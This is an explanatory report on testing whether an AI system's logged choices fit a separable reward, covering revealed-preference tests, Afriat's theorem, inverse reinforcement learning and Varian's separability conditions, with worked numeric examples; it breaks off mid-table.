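# Testing whether an AI system's choices fit a separable reward: the hardness results and what they mean for inferring reward from behaviour

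## The question, and the ideas from economics and machine learning it uses

A utility function assigns a number to every option a person or machine might choose, with higher numbers for better options. In machine learning, the corresponding number is the reward. A utility or reward is separable if it splits into parts that count independently of one another. For example, if a household's utility is separable into food and housing, its ranking of two meals does not depend on its rent. Economists have worked on tests for separability in household spending since the late 1960s. Much the same question now comes up for AI systems, whose decisions people can observe but whose aims they have to infer.

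Suppose an AI assistant does jobs on a company's computers. For each job it picks one of several plans, which differ in how helpful they are, what they cost and what they put at risk. One plan may carry a small chance of deleting files, and another a small chance of leaking them. An overseer has a log of the plans on offer and the assistant's picks, and wants to know whether the log fits a reward in which risk counts independently of helpfulness and cost. Sometimes two choices are enough to rule this out. For example, the assistant might choose the risk of deletion over the risk of a leak when both plans are cheap, but do the opposite when both are expensive and nothing else has changed. Setting ties aside, no such reward fits these choices, because the ranking of the two risks depends on cost. Real logs rarely contain choices that differ only in cost, so the overseer usually needs a more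 general test.

If a reward has separate parts, an overseer can deal with them one at a time. When risk is one of those parts, the overseer can study how the assistant ranks risks on whichever jobs are easiest to study, and expect the same ranking on the others. If the ranking is bad, the overseer can correct it without changing the rest of the reward. Separability also reduces the information needed for prediction, which is largely why economists like it. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues point out in *Revealed Preference Tests for Weak Separability* that when a group of goods is separable, the prices within the group and the total spent on it are enough to work out what a household buys from it.

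Some AI designers build the reward from separate parts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces a single opaque reward with five separate utilities, including deference to humans, truthfulness and ordinary task success, and weights them so that the safety terms take priority over the task whenever they conflict. Nayebi objects that the usual methods of training on human feedback merge every norm into one learned number, with no guarantee about which norm prevails. OpenAI used a simpler design for safety-related prompts when training GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) scored each response from 0 to 1 on both helpfulness and safety, and used the product of the two scores as the reward.

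The formula used to train a system does not determine what formula its choices fit, so other researchers work backwards from the choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave language models stylized medical cases in which the model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. They also asked each model how probable the disease was, since the same decision can fit quite different priorities under different beliefs. From the decisions and probabilities, they estimated how heavily each model weighed a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. The models described these weights poorly when asked, which is a good reason to infer them from decisions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the chosen one. On the Elo scale, used to rate chess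 players, a question that allowed a very helpful answer gained 204 points and one with a high risk of harm lost 120.

In both studies, the researchers fitted a formula with a separate term for each feature or each kind of error. Before fitting such a formula, the overseer wants to know whether any reward with separate parts fits the choices at all.

### Choice data, GARP and Afriat's theorem

Choice data are a finite list of observed choices, each with the options that were available. Rationalizing the data means finding a utility or reward under which every observed choice is a best available option. Economists usually work with prices and budgets. At observation t, a consumer faces prices pₜ and buys a bundle of goods xₜ. The bundle costs pₜ·xₜ (price times quantity, summed over the goods), and the available options are all the bundles that cost no more than that at those prices.

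The economic ideas of prices and budgets can also apply to AI systems. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve language models on a portfolio task and found that all of them were averse to financial risk, to differing degrees.

If a consumer bought x when y cost no more, then x is directly revealed preferred to y. If y cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the consumer could have bought y and had money left over for more of everything. These comparisons can be chained, so if x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles that contain a strict preference. If x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, then y must not be strictly and directly revealed preferred to x.

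Two observations are enough to break it. Let an assistant have 9 credits to spend on web searches and safety checks.

- On Monday a search costs 2 credits and a check costs 1. The assistant buys 4 searches and 1 check, for 9 credits.
- On Tuesday a search costs 1 credit and a check costs 2. The assistant buys 1 search and 4 checks, again for 9 credits.

Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 2 + 4 = 6 credits on Monday, so Monday's choice reveals a strict preference for Monday's bundle. But Monday's bundle would have cost only 4 + 2 = 6 credits on Tuesday, so Tuesday's choice reveals the reverse. No utility that rises with both goods can rationalize the pair. (The condition that utility rises is essential. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note, a utility that gives every bundle the same number rationalizes any data whatever.)

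It is fairly obvious that anyone who maximizes a rising utility will satisfy GARP. Afriat proved the surprising half in 1967, that GARP is also sufficient. By Afriat's theorem, the following conditions on a finite set of purchases are equivalent:

1. Some preference rationalizes the data under which every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per observation, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of observations s and t.
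4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility rationalizes the data.

The third condition turns a search over all possible utility functions into a search for a short list of numbers. One can read uₜ as the utility the consumer reached at observation t, and λₜ as the value of one more credit at that point. For the purchases above, the two inequalities are

u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − 3λ(Monday)

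u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − 3λ(Tuesday)

where each 3 is the gap between 9 credits and 6. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3 × (λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday)), which is impossible with positive λ's.

In a modified example, the assistant buys more of whatever is cheaper that day: 1 search and 7 checks on Monday, 7 searches and 1 check on Tuesday. Each bundle still costs 9 credits on the day it is bought but would cost 15 on the other, so neither choice reveals anything about the other bundle. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities. Afriat's construction then gives an explicit utility for a searches and b checks, namely the smaller of 2a + b − 9 and a + 2b − 9. Both purchased bundles score 0, and no affordable bundle on either day scores higher.

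That utility is one of many that would fit the choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes giving language models budget problems like these and scoring how far their answers depart from GARP. It cautions that a perfect score would show that some utility fits the answers, but not which one, and that the utility could be a terrible one.

### Rewards, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

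A shopper's purchase in these data is complete in itself, but an AI agent's action often matters mostly for what it makes possible later. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, an agent is in a state at each moment and takes an action, which leads to a next state, perhaps with some randomness. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on earlier history. The discounted return adds up the rewards over time, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

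For a tiny example, suppose the assistant has written a script. It can run the script at once, or test it first and run it at the next step; either way the job then ends, with no further reward. Running the script is worth 10 in helpfulness. Running it untested also brings a risk penalty of 6, and testing costs 1. With γ = 0.9, the two courses compare like this:

| Course of action | Helpfulness | Cost | Risk | Discounted return |
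|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at once | 10 | 0 | −6 | 4 |
| Test, then run | 9 | −1 | 0 | 8 |

The optimal policy is to test first. The reward is Markov because "tested" and "untested" are different states. If the state recorded only that a script existed, the risk penalty would depend on history, so no Markov reward could express it.

The columns also explain the choice. The assistant gives up one point of helpfulness to delay and one to cost, and avoids six points of risk. Researchers call this reward decomposition. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a study of people who saw such breakdowns, uses the same arithmetic. Its total reward is the sum over types, and it shows a bar for each type beside each action. By the time of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several groups had combined the technique with other kinds of explanation. All of this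 requires the separate columns, which an overseer with only a log of actions does not have.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the example, an overseer sees the assistant test and then run, and knows none of the rewards. Call the reward for testing x, for running a tested script y, and for running an untested script z. The observed policy is optimal exactly when

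x + 0.9y ≥ z.

The true values (−1, 10 and 4) satisfy this, but so do three zeros, and so do 5, −3 and 1, which reward testing itself and penalize running the tested script. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and added rules of thumb to pick one reward from the many that fit. They also distinguished two situations that call for different methods. In one, the observer knows the entire policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state. In the other, which they thought more realistic, the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

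Economists had been doing something very similar under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at closely related mathematics, and that in both, several rewards can rationalize the same behaviour. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, so the method can be useful in practice without identifying a unique reward.

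Unlike a choice in the shopping data, an action reveals how much the agent values that action together with everything it expects to follow, and the reward is only one part of that value. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates action values from rewards because a model that changes its forecast of what a partner will do may value an action differently while its preferences over outcomes stay the same.

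### Easy problems, hard problems and linear programs

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind. For example, "Does this data set satisfy GARP?" is a decision problem whose input is a list of prices and purchases. An algorithm solves a decision problem in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the length of the input. Computer scientists call the class of decision problems with such an algorithm P, and they use membership in P as a rough test of whether a problem is feasible to solve.

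GARP can be tested in polynomial time. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma draw a dot for each observation and an arrow from one dot to another whenever the first purchase reveals a preference over the second. The data violate GARP if any loop of arrows includes a strict preference. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the number of observations, so ten times the data takes about a hundred times as long. By contrast, trying every setting of n yes-or-no switches means checking 2ⁿ settings, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

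The larger class NP consists of the decision problems whose "yes" answers come with a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard the certificate may be to find. The standard example is 3SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each made of three literals, where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true at once, and a clause is true if at least one of its literals is. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives this instance:

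(P or Q or R) and (not-P or Q or not-R) and (P or not-Q or S) and (not-P or not-R or not-S)

The answer is yes, because all four clauses hold when P and Q are true and R and S are false. Checking this takes a few seconds. With thousands of variables, finding such an assignment may be much harder than checking it.

Computer scientists use reductions to compare the difficulty of problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns any input of A into an input of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Cook proved in 1971 that 3SAT is NP-complete, so to prove that another problem in NP is NP-complete, it is enough to reduce 3SAT to it. A reduction in the other direction, from the new problem to 3SAT,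 would show only that the new problem is no harder than 3SAT.

A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, and so prove that P = NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, so in practice researchers don't expect to find a method for an NP-complete problem that is both exact and fast on every input.

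Linear programs are among the easy problems, because algorithms can solve them in polynomial time. Solving a linear program means finding real numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints, in which unknowns may be multiplied by known numbers and added together, but not multiplied by each other. Often the solution must also make some linear quantity as large as possible. Afriat's inequalities are linear because the prices and bundles are known and only the u's and λ's are unknown. (Each λ must be positive, but multiplying all the u's and λ's by the same positive number doesn't affect whether the inequalities hold, so one can require each λ to be at least 1.) The inequality x + 0.9y ≥ z in the script example is also linear. On a larger scale, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses a linear program to decide whether any Markov reward ranks a chosen set of policies above the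 rest.

Some questions about choice data are less tractable. *Revealed preference theory* (Smeulders, Crama and Spieksma, 2019) surveys tests of whether choice data fit various kinds of utility. The computational complexity of these tests depends heavily on the kind of utility. The argument examined here starts from a result in economics that it is NP-complete to decide whether choice data fit a weakly separable utility, one in which the ranking of options within a group does not depend on anything outside the group. The argument's next step is that inferring a decomposable reward from an AI system's behaviour involves a test of that kind, so the inference must be computationally hard as well.

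## What it means for a utility or a reward to be separable

### Weak separability

The overseer wanted to know whether the assistant's ranking of two risks depends on what a plan costs or how helpful it is. Take helpfulness first. Let x be how helpful a plan is, and let y₁ and y₂ measure how well it protects files against deletion and against leaks. A utility u is weakly separable in the two kinds of protection if it has the form

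u(x, y₁, y₂) = U(x, s(y₁, y₂)),

where U rises with s. The function s is the sub-utility. It scores the two protections by themselves, and U can combine that score with helpfulness in any way that keeps U rising in s. At any fixed x, a higher s means a higher u, so the ranking of the pairs (y₁, y₂) is the same at every x.

Economists often state this in terms of rates of exchange. The marginal rate of substitution between y₁ and y₂ is how much y₂ the assistant would give up for a little more y₁, per unit of y₁. It equals the ratio of the two marginal utilities, which by the chain rule is

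(∂U/∂s · ∂s/∂y₁) / (∂U/∂s · ∂s/∂y₂) = (∂s/∂y₁) / (∂s/∂y₂).

The factor ∂U/∂s cancels, which removes x, so the rate of exchange between two goods in the group does not depend on the amount of any good outside it. This is the Leontief–Sono condition, named after work by Sono (1943) and Leontief (1947). Leontief also proved the converse locally: if a smooth, increasing utility meets the condition, then suitable functions U and s exist near any given point. The lecture chapter *Homotheticity and Separability* (2023) notes that extending this local form to all bundles is difficult.

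The utility x·y₁ + y₂ fails the condition because one unit of the first protection is worth x units of the second. At x = 1, a plan with protections (2, 1) scores 3 and a plan with protections (1, 3) scores 4. At x = 3, they score 7 and 6, so the ranking reverses.

The definition is asymmetric, so a utility can be weakly separable in the y's without being weakly separable in the x's. For example, x₁·s(y₁, y₂) + x₂ is weakly separable in the y's, but the rate of exchange between x₁ and x₂ is s, which depends on the y's. Some economists reserve "weakly separable" for utilities in which every group has its own ranking, as that chapter does. Cherchye and colleagues require this of only one group, which is the sense used here.

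Weak separability is trivial for a group of one good if more of that good is always better, because ten units then beat nine whatever else is in the bundle. If an overseer measures risk as a single number, and less is always better, risk will therefore be weakly separable from everything else, and the overseer learns nothing by finding this. The condition has content only when the group contains at least two things that the assistant might trade off against each other.

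Homothetic separability is a stricter version. It requires the sub-utility to be homothetic, which means that multiplying two bundles by the same positive number never changes how they compare. The sub-utility y₁·y₂ is homothetic. The sub-utility y₁ + √y₂ is not, because it gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same value but gives (4, 0) a higher value than (0, 4). A consumer with a homothetic sub-utility who spends twice as much on the group at the same prices buys twice as much of each good in it. Cherchye and colleagues note that homotheticity also guarantees that separability in quantities coincides with separability in prices. Without it, one can hold without the other.

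### Additive separability

A utility is additively separable if it is a sum with one term for each group, such as a(helpfulness) + b(cost) + c(risk). The amount an extra unit of helpfulness adds then does not depend on cost or risk. An additively separable utility is also weakly separable in each group and each union of groups, because the sum of the terms for those groups can serve as the sub-utility.

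The product x·s is not a sum, but its logarithm is, and taking the logarithm changes no ranking. So for choices among sure outcomes, the test is whether some increasing transformation of the utility is additive. Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959) gives the standard theorem. Suppose that preferences are continuous and that at least three groups matter, meaning that changing what is in the group sometimes changes how good the bundle is. If every union of groups is separable from the rest, an additive utility represents the preferences. For smooth utilities, Uzawa and Goldman's *A Note on Separability in Demand Analysis* (1964) and Gorman (1968) gave conditions on rates of exchange between goods. With three or more groups, the rate between goods in two different groups must not depend on anything in a third.

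Ten groups have more than a thousand unions, but Gorman showed that checking a few overlapping ones is enough. For example, if helpfulness and cost together are separable from risk, and cost and risk together are separable from helpfulness, then the remaining separability conditions follow and the utility is additive. The separability has to be strict, meaning that a better bundle within a group always makes the whole strictly better. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where Gorman's theorem fails without strictness.

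*Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* explains that the classical theorems assume a continuum of options, or at least enough options that adjusting one attribute can always exactly offset a change in another. These assumptions are sufficient but stronger than necessary. An AI system choosing among six plans has no such fine adjustments available, and a ranking of finitely many options can satisfy all the separability conditions without having any additive form.

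The theorem also requires three groups. With only two, say x and s, a utility U that rises in both makes each separable from the other, but U may still not be additive. The test for two groups uses the marginal rate of substitution between x and s. If some transformation of U equals f(x) + g(s), this rate is f′(x)/g′(s), because transforming a utility leaves its rates of exchange unchanged. The rate must therefore factor into a function of x times a function of s. For smooth utilities that rise in both arguments, this condition is also sufficient, because integrating the two factors recovers f and g.

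Now take

U = x + s + x·s²,

with x and s at least zero and s = s(y₁, y₂) as before. It has the form U(x, s(y)) and rises with s, so it is weakly separable. Its marginal rate of substitution between x and s is

(1 + s²) / (1 + 2xs).

If this factored, the product of its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) would equal the product of its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the first product is 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 and the second is 2 × 1 = 2. So no increasing transformation of U is additive, and weak separability doesn't imply additive separability.

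One can reach the same conclusion from choices alone, without calculus. Under U, the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both score 1, and (1, 2) and (3, 1) both score 7. If an additive utility f(x) + g(s) gave the same ranking, then

f(0) + g(1) = f(1) + g(0)

f(1) + g(2) = f(3) + g(1).

Adding these equations and cancelling gives f(0) + g(2) = f(3) + g(0), so the agent would have to be indifferent between (0, 2) and (3, 0), but U assigns them different values, 2 and 3.

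*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) uses weak separability as its example of a property that is computationally hard to test exactly. Additive utilities are a smaller class than weakly separable ones, so a hardness result for weak separability does not automatically apply to them.

### Sure outcomes and gambles

So far only the ranking of sure outcomes has mattered. Economists call a property ordinal if it depends only on that ranking, and cardinal if it also depends on the sizes of the differences between utilities. Weak separability is ordinal, and so is having an additive form after some increasing transformation. But being additive without a transformation is cardinal, because squaring x + s gives the same ranking but the result is no longer additive. *Homotheticity and Separability* proves that, when at least two goods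 matter, the only smooth increasing transformations that keep an additive utility additive are those that multiply it by a positive number and add a constant.

For a shopper choosing among known bundles, this is a technicality. For a reward it isn't, because an agent trained by reinforcement learning maximizes an expected total. Compare one agent whose reward is the product x·s with another whose reward is log x + log s. They rank all sure outcomes identically, as long as x and s are positive. The table shows what happens when outcomes are uncertain or spread over two steps. (The discount factor is 0.9, and the logarithms are natural.)

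| Prospect | Reward x·s | Reward log x + log s |
|---|---|---|
| Even gamble between (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| Even gamble between (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 2 | 0.69 |
| (1, 1) now, (2, 2) next | 4.6 | 1.25 |
| (1, 2) now, (2, 1) next | 3.8 | 1.32 |

In both gambles, x and s are each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The gambles differ only in whether the high values occur together. An agent with an additive reward must be indifferent between them, since the expectation of a sum depends only on the odds for each part. The product agent strictly prefers the high values together. The last two rows involve no chance, but the two agents still choose differently, because the sizes of reward differences also matter when rewards are added across time.

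So an overseer could never tell these agents apart from a log of one-step jobs with sure outcomes, however long the log. If the overseer concluded from it that the reward was additive, they would mispredict the product agent once its jobs involved risk or took several steps. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's reward for safety-related prompts was a product.

Weak separability doesn't carry over to gambles either. Suppose an agent with U = x + s + x·s² again chooses between s = 1.1 for sure and an even gamble between s = 0 and s = 2. At x = 0 it prefers the sure option (1.1 against 1), but at x = 1 it prefers the gamble (4 against 3.31). Its ranking of gambles over safety therefore depends on helpfulness, even though its ranking of sure safety levels never does. The overseer's plans carry chances of deletion and leakage, so it matters whether the y's stand for the final outcomes or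 for their probabilities. Even if an overseer establishes weak separability for outcomes, the assistant's attitude to gambles over them may still change with the rest of the plan.

### What "decomposable reward" can mean

Machine learning researchers use "separable reward" for several kinds of sum. The most common is the sum over time steps that makes up the discounted return, which an economist would call additive separability across time. This is somewhat restrictive, since a Markov reward cannot depend on history that the state leaves out. But it is a property of the return, so every agent with a Markov reward has it, even one whose reward at each step cannot be split into separate terms for helpfulness, cost and risk.

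A reward can also be a sum over the variables that describe the state, with one term for each variable. Many rewards can't be written this way. Suppose the state records whether a file is confidential and whether the assistant has sent it outside the company, and the reward is −10 if both are true and 0 otherwise. If this reward were additive, the values for "both" and "neither" would add up to the same total as the values for "only confidential" and "only sent". The totals are −10 and 0, so no sum of a confidentiality term and a sending term can represent this penalty for leaks. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 1,024 states, and a reward can have 1,024 independent values, but an additive reward has only 11 free numbers, a constant and one for each variable.

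We can write the leak example as a sum by adding a feature, "confidential and sent outside", with a weight of −10. This gives the third kind of sum, a weighted sum over named features. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) starts from a reward of this form. With such a reward, an imitator that matches the demonstrator's expected discounted total of each feature also earns the same expected return, whatever the unknown weights are.

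But if there is no limit on the features, no behaviour could count against the hypothesis. If every combination of state and action has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 everywhere else, then every reward is a weighted sum of features. Fixing the number of terms doesn't make the hypothesis testable if each term can depend on everything, because any reward r equals h + (r − h) for any function h. In the script example, running untested was worth 4 in total, which could be 10 for helpfulness and −6 for risk, or 100 and −96.

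In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) look for rewards that are weighted sums of infinitely many basis functions, such as the Legendre polynomials. They assume that the same functions can describe how the environment moves from state to state, and prove that if any reward makes the observed policy optimal, then some weighted sum of the basis functions does too. This result is useful for an algorithm that needs a convenient form to search over, but it also means that finding such a sum is no evidence that the agent's reward really has parts.

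The hypothesis rules out some patterns of choice only if the observer restricts the reward function beforehand. The observer can do this by fixing a short list of features or by fixing which variables each term may depend on, as additive separability does.

Fourth, the phrase can mean that the total reward is a task reward plus a residual that stands for constraints. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, use this split so that a robot can learn both the task and the demonstrator's constraints from demonstrations. In one simulation, an agent carries an object on a tray to a goal without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. They restrict the task reward to hand-picked features, here the positions of the tray and the goal, and leave the residual free. They then search the permitted task rewards for the one whose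 policy stays closest to the demonstrator's, and the rest of the total reward becomes the residual.

Across three simulated environments, the method achieved task-success rates up to 72 percent higher than the next best approach in new scenarios. But the decomposition doesn't restrict the total reward, because a free residual can make up any difference. The split is meaningful only because the task term is limited to chosen features. If that term were also free, it could equal the entire reward and leave a residual of zero. The success rates are evidence that the chosen split is useful for transferring constraints to new tasks, not that the demonstrator's reward was separable.

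### "Decomposable" environments

The "decomposability condition" in papers on inverse reinforcement learning is about which states can follow which, not about the reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced it. The condition holds if one can recover a function of the current state and a function of the next state from their sum.

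Gleave and Toyer call an environment decomposable if all of its states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, using different actions if necessary. Links also chain together, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. Their example of an environment that isn't decomposable is a grid coloured like a checkerboard, on which every action moves the agent to an adjacent square. The squares the agent can reach in one step from any given square are all the same colour, so no white square is ever linked to a black one. Adding an action that lets the agent stay where it is links all the squares.

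The same grid shows that the condition has nothing to do with separability. Suppose the reward on each square is its row number plus its column number, which makes it additive. The environment is then decomposable with the "stay" action but not without it. Replacing the sum with the product of the two numbers doesn't change either result.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call "decomposable" an unfortunate term, because the condition holds precisely when the states do *not* split into sets that the transitions keep apart. Their replacement, "reward-decomposable", is arguably more misleading for this report's purposes, because the condition it names is still about the transitions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses the older name, discussing the "decomposability condition" before replacing it with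 a condition on the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities. In all these papers, the condition helps determine when one can recover, up to a constant, a reward that depends only on the state.

The words "disentangled" and "β-separable" can cause the same confusion, because neither requires the reward to be a sum of separate terms for helpfulness, cost and risk. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition rules being considered. Dexter and colleagues call a problem "β-separable" if some suitably scaled reward makes the observed action better than every alternative, in every state, by at least β.

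## How finite choice data are tested for separability

An overseer with only a finite log can't compare the assistant's ranking of two risks at every level of helpfulness, and so can't check the definitions of separability directly. Economists instead look for conditions that a finite list of prices and purchases must satisfy to fit a separable utility function, as Afriat did for utility in general.

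One small data set is enough to try most of the tests. Suppose the assistant spends its credits on web searches, safety checks and test runs, in that order:

| | Prices | Bundle | Credits spent | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Day 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 5 |

On day 2 the assistant could have bought day 1's bundle with credits to spare, so its choice reveals a strict preference for day 2's bundle. On day 1 it couldn't afford day 2's bundle, so that day's choice reveals no preference between the two. The revealed preferences therefore contain no cycle, so the data satisfy GARP and some increasing utility function rationalizes them.

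### Varian's conditions for weak separability

Split each purchase into a bundle y of the goods in the group, bought at prices q, and a bundle x of everything else, bought at prices p. Varian (1983), in *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour*, characterized the data that fit a utility U(x, s(y)) in which both U and s are increasing and concave. Such a utility exists exactly when there are numbers Sₜ and positive numbers δₜ, one of each per observation, that meet two conditions:

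1. For every pair of observations t and v, Sₜ ≤ Sᵥ + δᵥ qᵥ·(yₜ − yᵥ).
2. The data satisfy GARP after one replaces the whole group by a single good, with quantity Sₜ and price 1/δₜ.

The first condition is Afriat's inequalities applied to the group alone, so it has a solution exactly when the purchases within the group satisfy GARP. One can read Sₜ as the sub-utility the assistant reached at observation t, and δₜ as the extra sub-utility one more credit spent on the group would have bought. A unit of sub-utility then costs 1/δₜ credits, so 1/δₜ serves as its price.

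The difficulty is in the second condition, because the new good's prices and quantities are both unknown. Writing out Afriat's inequalities for it gives

uₜ ≤ uᵥ + λᵥ pᵥ·(xₜ − xᵥ) + (λᵥ/δᵥ)(Sₜ − Sᵥ).

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, derive the coefficient λᵥ/δᵥ from the first-order conditions for a maximum. At an optimum, one more credit is worth λᵥ wherever the assistant spends it. Inside the group that credit buys δᵥ units of sub-utility, so each unit must be worth λᵥ/δᵥ. In the inequality, this unknown coefficient multiplies the unknown S's, which makes the system quadratic. Multiplying the inequality by δᵥ/λᵥ removes the coefficient from the S's, but then the unknown δᵥ/λᵥ multiplies the u's, so linear programming can't handle either version.

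In the example, the three possible groups of two goods give different results. Each cell below shows the cost of the group bundle the assistant chose that day, followed by the cost of the one it chose on the other day.

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 | GARP within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and checks | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | Violated |
| Searches and test runs | 2, 5 | 7, 3 | Satisfied |
| Checks and test runs | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | Satisfied |

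For searches and checks alone, the day 1 choice is revealed preferred to the day 2 choice, and the day 2 choice is revealed strictly preferred to the day 1 choice. In Varian's inequalities, day 1 requires S₂ ≤ S₁ and day 2 requires S₂ ≥ S₁ + δ₂. These cannot both hold when δ₂ is positive, so no utility that is weakly separable in searches and checks fits the data.

For checks and test runs, the inequalities reduce to δ₂ ≤ S₂ − S₁ ≤ δ₁. Take δ₁ = 2, δ₂ = 1 and S₂ − S₁ = 1.5. The price of sub-utility is then half a credit on day 1 and one credit on day 2. At day 1's prices, day 2's bundle costs 1 credit more in searches and 0.75 more in sub-utility, so it was unaffordable. At day 2's prices, day 1's bundle costs 3.5 credits less. As before, the only revealed preference is for day 2's bundle, so the data pass.

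The group of searches and test runs also passes, for instance with δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 0.5 and S₂ − S₁ = 2. But an overseer can't conclude that the assistant has one utility that is separable in both groups. Gorman's theorem on overlapping groups implies that a continuous utility strictly separable in both would also be separable in searches and checks, which the data rule out, so the two groups pass with different utilities.

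### Additive separability as a linear program

For additive separability, Varian's approach gives much simpler conditions. Suppose the total value is a sum of increasing, concave sub-utilities, one for each group. Then each group needs its own list of numbers fₜ such that

fₜ ≤ fᵥ + λᵥ pᵥ·(xₜ − xᵥ) for every pair of observations,

where p and x now cover only that group, and all the groups must use the same positive λ's. If each group could have its own λ's, the conditions would amount to GARP within each group. Sharing them matters because a credit has to be worth the same at the margin whichever group the assistant spends it on.

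Like Afriat's inequalities, these are linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can test them. The coefficient λᵥ/δᵥ is 1 here because, when total utility is a sum of sub-utilities, each extra unit of sub-utility adds one unit of total utility. Weak separability lets that rate vary between observations, which makes its test quadratic.

Treating each of the three goods as its own group, the inequalities for searches are

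f₂ ≤ f₁ + λ₁ and f₁ ≤ f₂ − 2λ₂,

which together give 2λ₂ ≤ λ₁. The corresponding pair for checks gives λ₁ ≤ λ₂. Both can't hold when the λ's are positive, so the data fail. The economics is simple enough. The assistant bought more searches on day 2 at twice the price, which under diminishing returns means a credit was worth at most half as much to it that day. But it also bought fewer checks at an unchanged price, which means a credit was worth at least as much.

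The result depends on the grouping, because these data fit a sum of two terms but not a sum of three. If checks and test runs form one group and searches another, the only requirements are 2λ₂ ≤ λ₁ and λ₂ ≤ λ₁, which λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1 satisfy. Afriat's construction then gives an explicit utility, equal to twice the number of searches plus the smaller of 2n − 6 and n − 2.5, where n is the number of checks and test runs together. The chosen bundles score 2 on day 1 and 5.5 on day 2, and no bundle affordable on either day scores higher than the one chosen that day.

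Economists sometimes use a stricter version in which every good has the same sub-utility, for example to model an agent that spreads consumption over several periods without discounting. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains that if this shared sub-utility is concave, the agent can never buy more of one good than of another that is strictly cheaper at the time. The assistant's purchases on day 2 are enough to violate this, since it bought two searches at 2 credits each and only one check at 1 credit.

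### The three-step procedure and its repair

For weak separability, the obvious way around the quadratic system is to fix some of the unknowns first. Varian's procedure does this in three steps:

1. Test the full data for GARP. If they fail, no rising utility fits, separable or not.
2. Test the group's data for GARP. If they fail, no utility that is weakly separable in the group fits.
3. Compute one particular set of S's and δ's that satisfies the group's inequalities, and test GARP with the group replaced by a single good. If the data pass, a weakly separable utility fits.

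The first two steps check necessary conditions, and the third checks a sufficient one. If the data pass the first two and fail the third, the result is inconclusive, because other values of S and δ might have passed. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that, because the procedure sets these numbers without regard to the GARP test that uses them, treating a third-step failure as a rejection biases the procedure towards rejecting separability.

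A two-day example from Quah (2014), in *A test for weakly separable preferences*, shows this happening. The group has two goods, and there are two goods outside it:

| | Group prices | Group bundle | Outside prices | Outside bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
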